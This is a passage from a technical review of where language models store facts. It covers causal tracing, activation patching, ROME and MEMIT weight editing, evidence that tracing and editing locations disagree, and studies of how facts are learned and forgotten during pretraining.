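To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues scored every vocabulary item against it, as the model does with its final vector, and looked at the top 50. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the list for Iron Man included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Deleting the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive early layers reduced it by about 88%, while deleting attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is loose because it counts related words, not true facts. For example, the list for Sukarno, the Indonesian president, included both "Jakarta" and "Bangkok".

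For the last stage, they checked whether the word that attention promoted most at the end of the prompt was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced attention's rate from 68.2% to 30.2%. The attention heads do more than copy the top-ranked word in the subject's vector, because the right answer ranked about 1,000th there on average. When they gave attention an early version of the subject's vector, from before most of the enrichment, extraction fell by up to half.

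Some of the information may come from the attention heads themselves. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. The comparison is approximate because it used raw embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that heads receive. Still, if an upper head's weights link "Needle" to "Seattle", part of the fact is stored well above the layers where the trace peaks.

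### From activations to weights

All three runs of a causal trace use the same weights, so a difference in the answer shows which activations carry useful information, but not which weights supplied it. Restoring a feed-forward layer's output may bring back "Seattle" because the layer's weights store the link between the tower and the city. The trace would look the same if the layer's input already contained the link and the layer converted it into a form that later layers could read.

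In the severing test, freezing the later feed-forward layers had more effect than it should have if the subject's vector held a readable "Seattle" from the start. But the test doesn't show whether those layers look up the fact or convert information already in the vector into a readable form. Freezing the layers also does more than switch them off, because the frozen outputs come from a scrambled subject and may push the model towards wrong answers.

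Showing that a site where a model recalls a fact is also where it stores the fact requires intervening on the model's weights. Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by editing weights, but Hase's group later found that the layer with the strongest trace is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) followed the subject's vectors layer by layer in two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze Merkel's vectors and still get "German". They then tested whether recall needed all the layers below it by passing Merkel's vectors through only a few selected layers and giving the layers in between the vectors from a prompt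 about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were not needed.

On average, processing of the subject could stop around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. The shortest routes the search found had about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as one. A third of LLaMA's routes and 78.6% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When the search continued into higher layers, it found a second route for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These second routes ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen.

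The depth at which the second routes ended depended on the intervention. When the skipped layers received an earlier copy of Merkel's own vectors instead of Gates's, the routes ended around layers 18 and 21, though they had about as many steps as before. It is also unclear whether a model uses these routes when nobody intervenes, as Hochman and colleagues acknowledge.

They conclude that facts are stored across several layers, and that the common view that facts are stored in specific feed-forward layers is too simple. The results show that recall in these models usually involves several layers, but they are weaker evidence about storage, for the same reason that causal tracing is. The group says that a layer on the route might take part of the answer from the weights, prepare the vector for that step, or convert the result afterwards. A route with six steps could therefore have one storage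 site or several.

### What the noise and the window contribute

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and got similar traces, as long as the noise was strong. When they used a third of the usual standard deviation, the total effect was very small, so there was little to restore. The drawback of strong noise is that it gives the model embeddings unlike any it was trained on.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the prompt by changing its subject instead of adding noise. For example, they ran the model on "The Colosseum is in" and restored activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in". On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, this mostly removed the clear feed-forward peak near layer 16, which was two to five times as high with noise.

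Part of the difference may come from what each method removes. A swap keeps what the two subjects share, such as being a famous building in a European capital, so the restored vector only has to supply what distinguishes them. Noise removes the shared information too, so recovery from noise may include information about what kind of thing the subject is. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model's internal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small had to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. The attention heads that copy the name normally gave the right person an average weight of 0.58. Under noise, they split their attention between the two people, at 0.26 and 0.21, and restoring the components that guide these heads repaired the pattern much less than it did after a swap. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise-based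 traces of facts are illusions. For some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

The importance of the last subject token depends on the unit of measurement. One alternative to probability is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" before the softmax. Zhang and Nanda added up the feed-forward effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the subject tokens in the middle of the name:

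| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had the larger combined effect. Probability exaggerates such contrasts because the same increase in an answer's logit changes its probability very little when that logit is far below the top one, and a great deal when it is close.

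Restoring a window of layers sharpens the peak too. The layer-17 result in GPT-2 XL comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring feed-forward layers together had a larger effect than restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten, and layer 15 alone had only a weak peak. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring the whole window may simply keep corrupted information out. In either case, the result comes from restoring the whole window and shouldn't be attributed to a single layer.

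A method that uses no noise also supports the broader pattern. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaced feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate those layers using only a few active units at a time. It then used gradients to select the units that contributed most to an answer. For 1,000 facts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, more than 75% of the selected units were at the last subject token or the last token of the prompt. Those at the subject were mostly in shallow layers, and those at the end were mostly in middle to deep layers. Because the transcoders replace only feed-forward layers, the method can't show whether attention contributes more or less than those layers do.

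### Rewording the question

The wording of a prompt can change which layer causal tracing identifies for a fact, though it should hardly matter if the trace found where the fact is stored. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives a few examples from GPT-2 XL. The traced layer for the Eiffel Tower's location was 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, it moved between 18 and 14.

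These examples come from a demonstration of a software tool, so we can't estimate from them how common such shifts are. The traces did tend to fall in the same region of the model, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs deeper study.

The prompts traced to layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Attention only carries information forwards, so in the clean runs the vector at "Tower" is the same for both prompts at every layer. The model's weights are also the same. If both peaks lie at the subject, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from the words that follow, which affect how the model uses the subject's vector, or from chance differences in the noise, neither of which depends on where the fact is stored.

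### Other models

Meng and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but attention in the first layers at the last subject token was more prominent than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or that the models may have to gather the pieces of the subject's name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers.

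The same ambiguity affects a larger comparison by Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which traced 17 models with 100 facts each. In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, the early feed-forward layers had the strongest effects at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, early attention also had strong effects, and the group singled it out as the larger contributor in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen showed the attention effect too, while the one built on LLaMA did not. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

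Their severing test gave the opposite result. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, severing the attention layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the indirect effect by only 8.25%, while severing the corresponding feed-forward layers reduced it by 83.55%. They argue that severing is a poor test of attention because information can travel by other routes. They then deleted each component's output at the last subject token, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were still related to the subject. Deleting early attention output in the Qwen models markedly reduced that number.

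All three results would also make sense if early attention in Qwen gathers the subject's name and feed-forward layers look up the facts. Without attention, the vector at "le" contains nothing about "Space" or "Need", so later layers have no way to identify the subject. Restoring attention's output in a noisy run would restore the name and allow the lookup. Severing the feed-forward layers would prevent the lookup even with the name present. On this reading, the Qwen traces show where the model assembles the name it uses to look up a fact, but not which weights store the fact.

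A model's family doesn't determine its pattern either. GPT-2 Large showed a strong early attention effect, unlike its relatives, and deleting early attention made LLaMA-3.2-3B lose many subject-related words. A small number of layers can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 Small has only 12 and showed no clear attention effect at the subject.

Masked diffusion models start with a block of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports weaker causal traces in these models than in left-to-right models, with recall apparently spread over more layers and positions. Lower confidence in the answers did not explain the difference.

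## Does a successful edit show where a fact was stored?

Causal tracing doesn't change a model's weights, so Meng's group followed it with an experiment that did. They reasoned that if the middle feed-forward layers store facts, writing a new fact into one of those layers should let the model use it like any other. Their method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

### Choosing a key and a value

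ROME treats $W$, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, as a linear associative memory that maps keys to values. To make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ that represents the tower and a value $v_*$ that produces the answer "Paris".

The key is the vector that normally enters $W$ at the last token of the subject's name. This vector varies a little with the preceding words, so Meng and colleagues averaged it over 50 short random texts, each followed by the name. To find the value, ROME replaces the layer's output at the same token with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent, without changing any weights, until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. Because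 the search runs on the whole model, the trial vector has to outweigh any other layers that raise the probability of "Seattle".

### The rank-one update

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training has made $W$ the matrix with the smallest total squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. Such a matrix satisfies

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

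The edited matrix $W'$ should keep this error as small as possible while returning the new value exactly, so that $W'k_* = v_*$. Adding this constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C = KK^\top$, leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

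$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using the constraint then gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value we want and the one $W$ currently returns. The whole change is one column times one row, so it has rank one.

$C$ records which directions the existing keys occupy. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ turns the edit away from directions that many keys use, so the edit disturbs other facts less. Nobody has a list of the keys in a real model, so Meng's group estimated $C$ from the vectors that enter $W$ while the model processes Wikipedia text.

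Take the Space Needle with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the Colosseum with the overlapping key $(1, 0)$. Seattle is again $(1, 1)$ and Rome $(1, -1)$. The least-squares memory returns both facts exactly despite the overlap:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let Paris be $(-1, 1)$. For the Space Needle's key, $C^{-1}k_* = (0, 1.25)$, and the denominator is $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$. The gap is $(-1, 1) - (1, 1) = (-2, 0)$, so

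$$W' = W + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle's key now returns $(-1, 1)$, which is Paris, and the Colosseum's key still returns $(1, -1)$. If we had left out $C$ and used $k_*$ as the row, the Space Needle's key would still have returned Paris, but the Colosseum's key would have returned $(-0.2, -1)$. A real layer holds far more keys than it has dimensions, so an edit can't leave every other key's output unchanged and can only keep the total change to them small.

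The edit changed one of the four weights, from 0.5 to −2, though the old answer had depended on all four. Even in this tiny memory, an edit changes the weights that separate the new answer from the old one, not all the weights that produced the old one.

### Many edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor called MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts together and spreads them over several layers. In GPT-J they used layers 3 to 8, which they selected with causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that the residual stream should carry at the last subject token after layer 8. It then works upwards. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each layer, MEMIT runs the model again,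 because a change in one layer alters the input to the next. The update for one layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ holds the gaps between the values wanted and the values returned so far, and $C_0$ is a weighted estimate of $C$. A larger weight protects old facts more strongly and lets the new values be less exact.

After 10,000 edits that added correct answers from a question-answering dataset, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions and 89.7% of reworded ones. With 10,000 successive ROME edits instead, GPT-J answered only 21.0% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

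### From successful edits to a claim about storage

To test single edits, Meng's group built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in essentially all of 7,500 test cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, the correct answer remained more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement also changed nearly every answer, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. In one example, ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

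The group also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over best to new wordings around the 18th layer, close to where the average causal trace had peaked. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

The edits show that a feed-forward matrix can hold an association in a form the rest of the model can use. The conclusion that the matrix held the original fact relies on editing and tracing both favouring the middle layers on average, which could happen for unrelated reasons. If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, it should also predict where that fact is easiest to edit.

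### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. ROME and MEMIT are known to work in layers 4 to 9, but the traces of many of these facts peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact and each of nine layers, the researchers measured the tracing effect and the rewrite score. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring feed-forward outputs. The rewrite score is the new answer's gain in probability after an edit at that layer, as a fraction of the largest possible gain.

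At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there tended to be slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Once you know which layer is being edited, knowing the tracing effect adds almost nothing to a prediction of whether the edit will work.

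Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure must come from the last layer, since ROME works almost perfectly at every other layer. ROME changes what a layer adds at the last subject token, and after the last layer there are no attention heads to carry that change to the end of the prompt. An edit there will therefore usually fail, regardless of where the fact is stored. Nearly every other edit succeeded, which left little variation for the tracing results to predict.

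Layer choice explained less of the variation in other measures of editing success, but the trace still added little. For reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%. The result was the same when the group repeated the test with GPT-2 XL, another dataset, or a different way of locating facts, which sets feed-forward outputs to zero. It also held for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where a link with editing should be easiest to find.

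A possible objection is that tracing and editing ask for different things. Tracing brings back a true answer from a damaged prompt, and ROME installs a false answer in an undamaged one. Hase's group therefore tried four other editing tasks:

- *Tracing reversal* makes the model give the answer it produced when noise corrupted the subject.
- *Fact erasure* makes the true answer less probable.
- *Fact amplification* makes the true answer more probable.
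- *Fact forcing* makes the model give the true answer even when noise corrupts the subject, which is closest to what tracing does.

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers, which limited how much any weight could change. The table shows the percentage of variation in rewrite scores explained by the layer alone, and by the layer and the trace together.

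| Editing task | ROME, layer | ROME, layer and trace | Five-layer fine-tuning, layer | Five-layer fine-tuning, layer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

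Tracing and editing agreed best on fact forcing, and only when the editing method was fine-tuning, where the trace added about three percentage points. The group attributes this to the noisy subject, because that is what distinguishes fact forcing from amplification. Erasure is a better test of storage, because if a trace found the weights that held a fact, those weights should be the best place to remove it. But for erasure, the trace added at most 0.3 points with any editing method.

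Hase and colleagues conclude that success at editing does not confirm a location found by tracing, because the results of the two methods are answers to different questions. They do not dismiss causal tracing, noting that it correctly identified the last subject token, where ROME works best on average. The results leave open whether the middle layers store facts, but editing success no longer counts as evidence that they do.

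### Overriding a fact

Suppose that an early layer adds Seattle's vector $(1, 1)$ at the last subject token and a later layer adds nothing there. If we use ROME to edit the later layer, it can find the vector $(-2, 0)$, because the two layers then add up to $(-1, 1)$, which is Paris. The edit succeeds completely even though the early layer still holds Seattle. Hase's group proposes a similar explanation for their results, which is that many layers could store a given fact but only some of them do. They also find it surprising that a fact can enter the stream at so many different depths, since swapping the layers of a transformer usually damages it badly.

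If edits override facts without removing them, it should be possible to get the old answers back. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports doing this with a single sparse mask, which switches off selected parts of the model. The study trained the mask on a small set of edits made with ROME and MEMIT. With the mask applied, edited models returned to their original answers for edited facts outside that set. A small mask can't contain the answers for facts it wasn't trained on, so the edited weights must still have held them. Applying the mask during editing also made new edits less effective, which suggests that many different edits work through a shared mechanism.

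*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely words after 46% of ROME edits. This is weaker evidence, because a well-known city such as Seattle could rank that high for any question about where a building stands.

A further experiment shows that an edit can add a fact in a place where the model had stored no such fact. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) took a model built like the smallest GPT-2 and wrote an association it lacked into one spare feed-forward neuron, calculating the key and value directly from the model's weights. The target word rose from 578th place to first, and the model's loss on other text increased by 0.25%. A rank-one update that moved the target into the top ten increased that loss forty times as much.

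Oskin also found that a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Some layers may therefore be better places to edit simply because later layers preserve what the edit adds, which would be true even for facts the model had never learned.

### Several routes to one answer

Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation for the mismatch, based on the routes they found through LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their search makes the largest jumps it can. For the prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, it starts with the embeddings of her name and looks for the highest layer that can receive them directly with the model still answering "German". The skipped layers process Bill Gates's name instead. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 fails and a jump to layer 4 works. The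 search then continues from the output of layer 4 and finds that the next jump can reach layer 8. It stops when the model can answer from Merkel's vectors without processing them further.

Most facts also had a second, deeper route. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining early steps from the first route to later steps from the second still produced the right answer. In LLaMA, the vectors at the end of the first route were often not enough by themselves. The model lost the answer in 44.5% of cases when every earlier layer processed the other name, so later tokens must sometimes read information from the subject partway along the route.

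Hochman's group suggests that an edit works when it changes a step that recall depends on, whether or not the model retrieves the fact at that step. A layer that only prepares Merkel's vector for a later lookup could then be a good place to edit. This fits the idea that recall involves several kinds of work, but the group did not edit either model, so the explanation is untested. It is also hard to reconcile with the range of layers at which ROME succeeds. On average, the first routes ended in the lowest quarter of each model, but ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. Unless GPT-J recalls facts much later than the other two models, an edit that deep comes after the necessary steps, and overriding is the simpler explanation.

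### Two diffusion models, two results

Causal tracing and editing sometimes point to the same layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models, including LLaDA and Dream. It edited four neighbouring layers at a time and compared edit success with the average causal trace for those layers. In LLaDA, the rank correlation was 0.98, so layers with stronger traces were almost always better to edit. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because the traces faded after the early and middle layers while edits worked over a much wider range.

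A faulty trace does not explain the result for Dream. The study also located recall with gradients and by setting feed-forward outputs to zero, and in Dream both methods had a rank correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing. The editing results did not match any of the three methods. A smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, showed a similar mismatch between tokens. Its trace was strongest at the first subject token, but edits worked better at the last one.

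The LLaDA result does not contradict the finding from Hase's group, because it compares averages for each layer, as the original argument for ROME did. Both curves could fall with depth in LLaDA even if the trace of a particular fact did not indicate where to edit it. The editing layers in the LLaDA study were chosen by trying them out.

### What edits leave undone

Many failures of edited models are evidence against editing as a tool but reveal little about where facts are stored. One concerns how researchers score edits whose new answer has several tokens. Under teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens when it scores the later ones, so one mistake can't cause others. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method did worse when models had to generate the answer themselves, and that the weaker methods lost most. Teacher forcing can't have inflated the first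 ROME results much, though, because about 98% of CounterFact's answers are single tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary.

Longer answers caused a more specific problem in diffusion models. MEMIT succeeded on 92% of one-token answers in LLaDA but only 27% of four-token answers. The original search for a value considered only fully masked answers, but during generation the model also processes partly filled ones. Including these in the search raised success on four-token answers to 73%, with the edited layers unchanged. The earlier failures therefore can't have meant that the edits were in the wrong place.

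The damage from a long series of edits also depends mostly on how the edits are written into the weights. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J repeatedly and found that MEMIT withstood many more edits than ROME, which could destabilize the model with a single edit. The study suggests that MEMIT is more robust because a model stores a fact in several layers. But spreading an edit across layers also makes the change to each matrix smaller, which might explain MEMIT's robustness on its own. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) links the damage from ROME to the edited matrix drifting from its original state. According to Barez and colleagues, more recent methods have largely reduced the side effects. One of them, AlphaEdit, searches for its values as MEMIT does but limits the weight changes to directions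 that the facts it protects do not use.

We can learn more about what an edit installs from cases where it ignores part of a sentence's meaning. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) edited models with negated statements, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux", a French actress, "is *not* English". The word "not" made little difference, either in the edit or in later questions. The edits seem to have tied the name to "English" regardless of the words in between. ROME's design makes this likely, because it adds the new value at the end of the name, before the model has processed "is" or "is not".

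Questions that need two steps show a related problem. After ROME changed the fact needed for the first step, models often gave the answer to that step and stopped. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might answer "Paris" when asked which country it is in. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* reports rates of up to 55.8% for this error, compared with 3.2% in unedited GPT-J, and attributes it to a new signal so strong that it overwhelms the second step. Facts learned in training evidently don't behave this way, so an edited fact can pass simple tests without being stored in the weights in the same form as a learned one.

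Edits also fail to carry through to the implications of a changed fact. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) recounts a finding by Cohen and colleagues that an edited model can end up with an incoherent picture of the world. For example, it might place the Space Needle in Paris but still in Washington State. This doesn't prove that the edit missed the original fact, because the model may have learned the city and the state separately. In that case, changing one would leave the other alone even if the edit hit exactly the right weights. Meng's group makes a similar point about the direction in which a fact is recalled. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change its answer about Seattle's most famous landmark, and they treat these as two facts that need two edits.

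Nishi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using facts designed to depend on one another. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three rings, each in a different order, and trained a two-layer transformer on statements about which entities lay up to four places apart. The model's internal vectors for the entities reproduced the rings. Using ROME to give one entity a new neighbour also distorted the vectors of many other entities, and the distortion grew with the distance between the old and new neighbours. They found similar effects in Llama models when they edited facts about the days of the week, which the models also arrange in a ring. For such facts, the edited layer has no separate entry for an edit to replace.

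## When in pretraining does a model learn a fact?

Studies of when a model learns a fact mostly track its answers rather than examine its weights. For real facts, researchers test successive checkpoints and record the probability of the right answer, or whether the model gives it. This shows when the answer improved, but not which text improved it. To find that out, some researchers insert invented facts into the training data at chosen steps.

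### Picking a date from a learning curve

The table gives an invented history for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown".

| Step | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Seattle" | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Strongest wrong word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

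By step 5,000 the probability of "Seattle" has risen fiftyfold, and at step 10,000 "Seattle" becomes the model's top prediction. If we count the fact as learned when that probability first passes 0.6, the model learns it at step 60,000. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 would give steps 20,000 and 100,000. If we also require the probability to stay above 0.6 from then on, the result changes from step 60,000 to step 100,000, because the probability dips below 0.6 at step 80,000.

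Real curves can be rougher than this one. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for viewing a model's predictions across checkpoints, includes the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top word at step 8,000, but it was the top word at only 10 of 38 checkpoints. Its probability was 3% at step 32,000 and 8.2% at step 143,000, the last checkpoint. For a prompt about what water is made of, "oxygen" also became the top word at step 8,000 but was no longer the top word by the end.

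Accuracy averages over many facts, so it hides such reversals. If a model learns fifty facts between two checkpoints and forgets fifty others, its accuracy stays the same. *LMEnt* (2025), which studied models together with their pretraining data, found that the models both learned and forgot facts throughout training.

### Inserting facts at known steps

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 120 Wikipedia-style passages, including one about a Martian government, and inserted them into OLMo's training data. They resumed training from checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted 40 passages ten times each in identical form, 100 steps apart. Another 40 also appeared ten times, but paraphrased differently each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. After 1,000 steps, training continued for 1,500 more steps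 on ordinary text.

Each passage had fifteen fill-in sentences to test it, 1,800 in all. Five were *memorization* probes copied from the passage, such as one saying that Mars underwent political reform under "Zorgon's leadership". Five *semantic* probes reworded those sentences but kept the same endings. The other five were *compositional* probes, which required the model to combine several sentences from the passage, for example to name the moon with which Mars made a historic agreement.

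The probability of the correct ending rose after every insertion, most for memorization probes and least for compositional ones. On average, one insertion raised the log probability by at most about 0.8, which is a factor of about 2.2 in probability. The first insertion of a passage had the largest effect. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per insertion than the smaller one.

Between insertions the gains shrank. To measure this, Chang's group compared the log probability $\ell$ at $t$ steps after the last peak with its value before the first insertion:

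$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

$R$ is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. It fell almost linearly with the logarithm of $t$, so the decline is logarithmic, though the group calls it a power law. For memorization of identical passages at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, $R$ fell by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in $t$.

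Identical passages produced larger jumps than paraphrased ones, even on the semantic and compositional probes. But the larger jumps tended to fade faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups were at a similar level. Paraphrasing nearly closed the gap between memorization and semantic probes. Chang and colleagues suggest that removing duplicates from training data helps because a model trained on repeated text learns the original wording more than the fact.

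The experiment measured probabilities but did not test whether the model would state an invented fact when asked. It also did not cover the first 170 billion tokens, which include any early plateau before a model can learn facts about individuals.

### Why a rare fact may never accumulate

Suppose the answer to a factual question starts with a probability of 0.001, and each exposure to the fact adds 0.6 to the answer's log probability. Suppose also that gains from separate exposures add up, and that each loses a quarter of its original size with every tenfold increase in training steps since the exposure. Then 75% of a gain is left after 10 steps, 50% after 100, 25% after 1,000, and nothing after 10,000.

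If the fact occurs once every 10,000 steps, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, so the probability repeatedly rises to 0.0018 and falls back to 0.001 throughout training. With one exposure every 1,000 steps, the remaining gains from nine earlier exposures add up to 0.52 just before each new one, and the probability is 0.0017. With one every 100 steps, the remaining gains add up to 6.3, and the probability is about 0.55. Over 100,000 steps, these facts would occur 10, 100 and 1,000 times. Going from 100 to 1,000 exposures makes the answer more than 300 times as probable.

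Chang and colleagues define a fact's learnability threshold as the longest interval between its appearances in training at which a model can still learn it. From a fitted line, they estimate a threshold of about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, for memorization of identical passages at the 500-billion-token checkpoint. They propose that facts separated by longer intervals never appear in the model's answers, however long training continues.

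The proposal depends on gains disappearing completely, but the group followed the decline for only about 1,600 steps, and over that range a slow decline looks much like a total one. If 5% of each gain in the example were permanent, a hundred exposures would leave a gain of 3.0 in log probability however far apart they were, making the answer twenty times as probable.

Batch size changes the threshold too. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 lowered the zero point from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of that drop comes from counting in tokens, because each step covered a sixteenth as many. In steps, it fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Tokens are still the better unit for judging whether a fact is too rare, since they reflect how thinly it is spread through the corpus. Each insertion also had a larger immediate effect in the small batch, where the passage made up more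 of the update.

### How much frequency explains

If models accumulate facts through repeated exposure, common facts should appear in their answers earlier and more reliably than rare ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on real facts in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They asked OLMo-7B 1,197 questions in 12 languages, at checkpoints up to step 400,000, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of each fact.

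In English, accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000, after 209 billion tokens, and hardly improved afterwards. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off before step 2,000, while accuracy in French, Spanish and Catalan continued to improve. Across all languages, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated weakly with the probability of a correct answer at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but the correlation was 0.95 at step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000.

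These correlations must describe averages over facts of similar frequency, since any single answer is either right or wrong. Frequency is a weaker predictor of whether the model knows an individual fact. Liu and colleagues also chose a cut-off frequency for each language and predicted that the model would know every fact above it and none below. The best English cut-off, 108 documents, gave the right prediction for 82% of facts, but predicting that the model knows every fact would have been right for about 80%. In Spanish and French, the best cut-offs were right for 60% and 64%. The counts for these languages are also less reliable, because names such as "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French documents.

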